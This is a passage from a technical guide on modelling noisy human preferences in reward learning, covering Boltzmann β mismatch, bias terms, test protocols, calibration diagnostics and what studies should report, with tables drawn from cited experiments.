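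Another version averaged the bias scores of the two replies, so that β no longer depended on which reply the person had picked. This is a legitimate noise model, but it scored 9.4% on BRU, no better than the 9.9% of a fixed β. The improvement came entirely from letting β depend on the person's answer, which means reweighting the data according to the detector's scores.

Reweighting is reasonable when the detector uses information that the simulated annotators missed. The natural comparison would then be a reward model trained directly on the detector's outputs, without the annotators' answers. The study compared the method only with fixed and random values of β, so it doesn't show how much those answers contributed.

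The same outside information could go into a proper noise model. Suppose the detector identifies only which reply a bias favours, and calibration shows that the bias adds 2.1 to the log-odds of choosing that reply. If the correct reply is better by 1 and β is 1, the log-odds of the biased choice are 2.1 − 1 = 1.1, which gives the same 75% majority. A learner that includes this bias term recovers the true gap of 1 from those answers, and its probabilities add up to one. The learner needs an estimate of the bias's strength, but judging by Chan and colleagues' results, a rough estimate may often be enough.

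Both approaches let someone other than the annotator decide what counts as a bias. This is easy to defend in the Linda problem, because B can't be more probable than A, but harder when a person chooses a longer or more flattering reply, since her choice may reflect a bias or simply what she likes. The paper acknowledges the risk of paternalism, but says it overrides people only where psychologists have long documented irrational choices. A detector applied to ordinary preference data would have to be limited to those cases too, and the study doesn't test whether it would be.

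### When to keep the Boltzmann model

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that Boltzmann rationality treats departures from the best choice as random, when many follow predictably from people's limited time, memory and attention. They would rather model how a person with those limits reasons. They also doubt that a single reward function always underlies people's noisy answers. If someone can't weigh honesty against kindness on one scale, her changing answers may not be errors, and adjusting β or adding a term for bias would not fix the model.

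The case for keeping the Boltzmann model is mostly practical. The model has one parameter, which a designer can estimate roughly from a few dozen answers, and a fitted β accounts for some biases that nobody has identified. A richer model needs more information, and choices alone may not be enough to separate a bias from a preference, as the example of longer replies shows. Hong and colleagues cite a 2019 study that found it difficult to learn biases from demonstrations without prior knowledge. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, the large gains came when the learner was given the type of irrationality in advance.

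The Boltzmann model is a sensible default as long as people choose the better option more often than not. If designers know the direction of a bias, they should add a term for it rather than lower β. Calibration questions with known answers can show when this is necessary. Different gaps in value between the options, or separate β values, could explain why people are right 90% of the time on one kind of question and 65% on another, but no positive β can explain why they are reliably right less than half the time.

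## Testing a method under mismatched noise and reporting the result

A matched simulation tests a method under its own assumptions. If the learner fails, the code may be wrong, the approximations may be too rough, or the learner may have had too few answers. Success makes these problems unlikely for the kind of person the simulation describes, but it isn't evidence that real people answer that way.

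In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tested a method on simulated and real people. They used a language model to find ten dimensions that matter for a given kind of choice, such as privacy in moral dilemmas or suspense in films. A program then used 20 of a person's choices to estimate the weight she puts on each dimension. In two conditions, the program also showed her what it inferred from each choice, and she could remove or correct the inference.

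Each simulated participant's choices depend on two or three of the ten dimensions and follow the logistic formula with β_sim = 2. The learner uses the same formula with an implicit β_model of 1, but it can rescale its weights, so the difference mostly affects the size of the weights. The table shows the gain in accuracy on held-out choices, in percentage points, with the same settings for simulated and real participants.

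| | Dilemmas, simulated | Dilemmas, people | Films, simulated | Films, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten discovered dimensions instead of ten random ones | 6.5 | 7.3 | 9.6 | 4.6 |
| Further gain from removing inferences | 3.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Further gain from correcting inferences | 5.7 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

The first gain was partly built into the simulation, because the simulated participants cared about nothing outside the ten dimensions. Only the experiments with people, about 150 per condition, could show that the dimensions capture real preferences. All four gains from feedback were larger in the simulation than among people, where only the 1.8 was statistically significant. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest that people over- or under-report some dimensions, or that the simulation used poor settings. Poor settings can't explain the differences in the table, because both sides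 used the same ones.

Chance may partly explain these results. The comparison in the first row doesn't use feedback, so the simulation in effect ran it three times, once for each group of 50 simulated participants. The gains on dilemmas were 6.5, 5.4 and 2.2 points. The third group also had the 5.7-point gain from feedback, which may be so large because the learner happened to do badly in that group without feedback.

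### A test protocol

The tests below start from the matched case and move away from it one step at a time.

| Test | What the experimenter changes | What a drop in performance would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Matched baseline | Nothing | Against a learner that knows the true reward: too few answers, or a fault in the method |
| Matched, with more noise | Lowers β_sim and β_model together | The answers carry less information |
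| Mismatched β | Changes β_model and keeps β_sim | The method depends on having the right β |
| Different noise family | Replaces logistic noise with normal or heavier-tailed errors | The method depends on the exact shape of the curve |
| Lapse rate | Moves some mistakes to easy questions | Single mistakes at wide gaps have too much influence |
| Systematic bias | Adds a constant push, for example towards longer replies | The learner takes the bias for a preference |
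| Real answers | Replaces the simulated person | People differ from the simulation in some way that the other tests left out |

The second and third tests together form a grid. The table shows this grid for the earlier learner that compares two options whose rewards differ by 1 and stops once it assigns 95% probability to one being better. Each cell gives how often the learner picks the better option, with the average number of questions in brackets.

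| | β_model = 0.5 | β_model = 1 | β_model = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β_sim = 0.5 | 95.3% (22) | 81.8% (8) | 73.1% (4) |
| β_sim = 1 | 99.8% (13) | 95.3% (6) | 88.1% (3) |
| β_sim = 2 | over 99.9% (8) | 99.8% (4) | 98.2% (3) |

In the three matched cells, which run from top left to bottom right, the learner is right at least 95% of the time. It needs more questions when the answers are noisier: 22 for the least consistent person and 3 for the most consistent. Along the top row, the person stays the same while β_model rises to four times the true value, and accuracy falls from 95% to 73%.

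An experimenter who kept β_model at 1 and varied only β_sim would see just the middle column, where accuracy falls to 82% for the noisiest person. A learner with the right β reaches 95% with the same person by asking 14 more questions. Without that comparison, the experimenter could wrongly conclude that noise made the drop unavoidable.

If changing β_model affects the regret of a learner that should be able to rescale its rewards freely, something is limiting the rescaling, such as a prior, weight decay or a short training run.

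For the noise-family and lapse tests, the experimenter should solve for β_sim again so that the flip rate stays at its baseline level. Otherwise a drop in performance could come from more mistakes alone. The bias test needs at least two sample sizes, because regret from random noise shrinks as answers accumulate, while regret from a bias levels off above zero.

Every cell should use the same questions, true reward functions and random seeds. The program can draw one random number between 0 and 1 for each question and reuse it in every cell. The simulated person picks the better option whenever that number is below the probability of choosing it. At a gap of 1, lowering β_sim from 1 to 0.5 changes 11% of the answers. With fresh random numbers in each cell, 44% would differ, mostly by chance.

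Active learners complicate this because they choose their own questions. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* argues against giving every learner the same sequence, since that sequence might suit one of them by chance. A reasonable compromise is to fix the pool of candidate questions and let each learner choose from it, then repeat the test with one fixed sequence to see how much of the difference comes from inference. Liu and colleagues altered β_model only for question selection, so they did not test its effect on inference.

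Researchers cannot calculate regret with real people, but they can check predictions against held-out answers and ask people to judge the result. These two measures may give different results. In the film study by Wojtowicz and colleagues, participants who could remove inferences clearly preferred the profile that used their feedback, although it predicted their choices no better.

### Two studies of mismatched noise

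Mikkola and colleagues varied the type of noise as well as its level. They tested three two-dimensional densities, with ten runs each. Their learner always assumed Gumbel errors with a standard deviation of 1, which is the Boltzmann model with β_model = 1.28. The table gives the average distance between the learned and true densities, where lower is better.

| True errors | One crescent | Two crescents | Ring |
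|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel, as assumed | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Normal, same standard deviation | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Exponential, same standard deviation | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Normal, 5 times the standard deviation | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Gumbel, 6.4 times | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Exponential, 10 times | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

Assuming the wrong noise family did no clear harm when the standard deviation was held at 1. Results on both crescent densities were slightly better than with matched noise, though every difference is within two standard errors if the runs were independent. Much larger mismatches did more damage, especially on the single crescent, but even the largest of these distances is below those of an earlier method, which ranged from 0.87 to 1.37 on the same densities with answers at β_sim = 1.28.

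The experiment never varied the assumed noise, so it covers only one column of the grid. Its noise settings are also easy to misread, because a larger value of the paper's noise parameter, s, means more noise for Gumbel and normal errors but less for exponential ones. At s = 0.1, the exponential errors are about 78 times as spread out as the Gumbel errors.

Another test used answers that were not generated by a noise formula. The language model Claude 3 Haiku answered 220 comparisons about housing in California, and the learner estimated the model's beliefs from its answers. The estimated average of the income variable was 5.89, compared with 3.87 in real housing data. Because nobody knows the model's true beliefs, the difference could be an error by the learner or a mistaken belief of the model. The earlier method got 5.83 from comparisons of the same kind, so the difference probably comes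 from the answers or from an assumption that both methods share.

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* tested different kinds of departures. In its simulations, a decision rule picks one of five candidates, for example to receive a kidney. Each candidate has five features between 0 and 1, and the person's weights on them sum to 1. The researchers drew 40 sets of true weights and used β = 10 for both the person and the learner. At this β, the flip rate on random pairs is about 12% if one feature has all the weight, and higher if the weight is spread out.

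The simulated person followed the logistic model except when she was indifferent or torn between conflicting features. In those cases she used one of three other rules, while the learner still assumed the logistic model. Average regret is the average reward the learned rule loses, divided by the typical reward difference between the best and worst candidates. Worst-case regret is the reward it loses on its worst decision, divided by the largest such difference.

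| What the person does when undecided | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows her most important decisive feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like herself | 2.6% | 39% |

The errors in the learned weights were between 14% and 24% of the largest possible error. All three departures would seem harmless if a study reported only average regret, but serious if it reported only weight errors. The bias towards similar candidates increased both measures of regret the most, because it moved the learned weights towards the person's own features in 35 of 40 runs.

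The same paper compared its learner with the flexible noise model to one that correctly assumed logistic noise. When people could report that they were torn or indifferent, the two learned at practically the same speed. The flexible learner was slower when people had to choose, or when the experimenter discarded their undecided answers. Because the noise was logistic, the comparison measures how much leaving the form of the noise open slows learning, but doesn't test whether a flexible learner does better when people's errors have another form.

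### Checking predictions against held-out answers

Two diagnostics work with both simulated and real people. One is the held-out log-likelihood, which is the average log probability the learner assigned to answers left out of its training data. The other compares predicted and observed answer rates. The researcher groups held-out questions by the predicted probability of the learner's top-ranked option, then counts how often people chose that option.

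Suppose a learner that can't rescale its rewards gives one option in each of a group of questions a 95% chance of being chosen, and people choose that option 73% of the time. The log-odds are 2.94 and 0.99, a ratio of about three. If the learned reward gaps are right, the assumed β is about three times too high. With 100 answers in the group, sampling error alone means the ratio could be between about 2 and 5.

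Ranking accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, because dividing all the predicted log-odds by three never changes which option the learner prefers. Accuracy is 73% before and after. The log-likelihood per answer does change, from −0.85 for predictions of 95% to −0.58 for predictions of 73%. Predicting 50% every time would score −0.69, so the overconfident learner scores worse than that even though it usually names the right option.

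A single group of questions isn't enough to identify the cause. A lapse rate of 24% would also turn a predicted 95% into 73%, but the two explanations lead to different predictions for other groups of questions.

| Predicted | Observed if β_model is three times too high | Observed if the lapse rate is 24% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 53% | 55% |
| 75% | 59% | 63% |
| 95% | 73% | 73% |
| 99% | 82% | 75% |

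With a wrong β, the observed rate keeps rising as the predictions become more confident. With lapses, it can never exceed 76%.

Averages can hide a systematic bias. Suppose the learner ignores length, but people's bias towards longer replies adds 1 to their log-odds of choosing the longer one. When the learner predicts 75% for the longer reply, people choose it 89% of the time. When it predicts 75% for the shorter reply, people choose it 52% of the time. If both cases are equally common, the average is 71%, close to the prediction. The researcher has to split the answers by length to see the problem. Even this split won't reveal the bias if length is one of the learner's features, because the learner will have treated the bias as a preference.

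If a learner that can rescale its rewards is too confident about held-out answers, the cause is more likely to be overfitting than a wrong β_model, especially when the learner fits ten weights to as few as 20 answers. If overfitting is the cause, training on more answers should bring the predicted and observed rates closer together.

The held-out questions should be a random sample. An active learner tends to select questions whose answers it predicts with low confidence, so testing on those questions would check few confident predictions.

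### Why accurate predictions are not enough

Held-out answers usually concern the same kind of behaviour as the training data, but a robot that maximises the learned reward may do things that nobody compared. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this with simulated robots. They fitted a neural network to 52,326 noise-free comparisons per task, trained a policy on the learned reward and compared it with a policy trained on the true reward.

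| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In most of the feeding clips, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth. The robot therefore pushed the spoon towards the back of the person's head. The test comparisons contained little of this behaviour, so they did not reveal the error.

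Tien and colleagues then repeated the training with noisy simulated people modelled on those in B-Pref. Test accuracy stayed high while the policies got much worse. Training on answers from a simulated person with β_sim = 1 gave test accuracy at least as high as training on error-free answers, but that simulated person had mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs in the datasets where Tien and colleagues counted the errors.

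They also used EPIC, a distance that ignores differences in scale, to measure how far each learned reward was from the true one in the feeding task. On the training data, the reward learned from noisy answers was closer to the true reward than the one learned from error-free answers (0.136 against 0.165). But in the situations that the trained policies reached, it was further away (0.164 against 0.130). These are averages of only three runs, but they fit the other results.

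The learner's formula has an implicit β of 1, the same as the noisy person's, and a neural network can rescale its rewards anyway, so a wrong β_model does not explain this failure. Regret therefore belongs in the matched baseline as well as in the mismatched tests. The noise-free results also show that noise worsened an existing problem.

High regret can come from the learned reward function or from training the policy on it. Tien and colleagues distinguish the two causes by using the learned reward to score both the poor policy and a better one. In the reaching task, the failing policy scored 45.0 and the good one 3.4, so the problem was in the learned reward. In a simulated running task with the same number of comparisons, the weaker policy scored 191 and the better one 816, so the learned reward ranked them correctly and policy training had failed to find the better behaviour.

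### What to report

Readers can interpret an experiment with simulated answers if the study states:

- β_sim and β_model as separate values, including a β of 1 that the formula leaves out, and any lapse rate or bias
- the units of reward, and whether the learner can rescale them
- the flip rate on a fixed pool of questions, and on the questions that the learner actually asked
- how the researchers chose β_model: by default, by judgement, by calibration or by inferring it with the reward
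- whether they gave the learner β_sim

It is easy to leave out the flip rate, and readers then struggle to reconstruct it. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe their simulated participants with β_sim = 2 but no flip rate, so their simulated accuracies of 56% to 65% without feedback are hard to judge. If the participants gave the wrong answer 35% of the time, even a perfect learner could predict only 65% of their choices. Tien and colleagues do give the rate for their simulated person with β_sim = 1. She made less than a third as many errors as another simulated person in their study, whose answers the program reversed 10% of the time.

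For an experiment with equally common gaps of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 minutes, a complete statement could be: "Reward is minutes saved. The simulated person has β_sim = 1 per minute, no lapses and a flip rate of 19.6% on the fixed question set, which every learner answered in full. We did not give the learner β_sim, and it cannot rescale rewards. It assumes β_model = 0.85, which we fitted to 20 answers about a known reward function."
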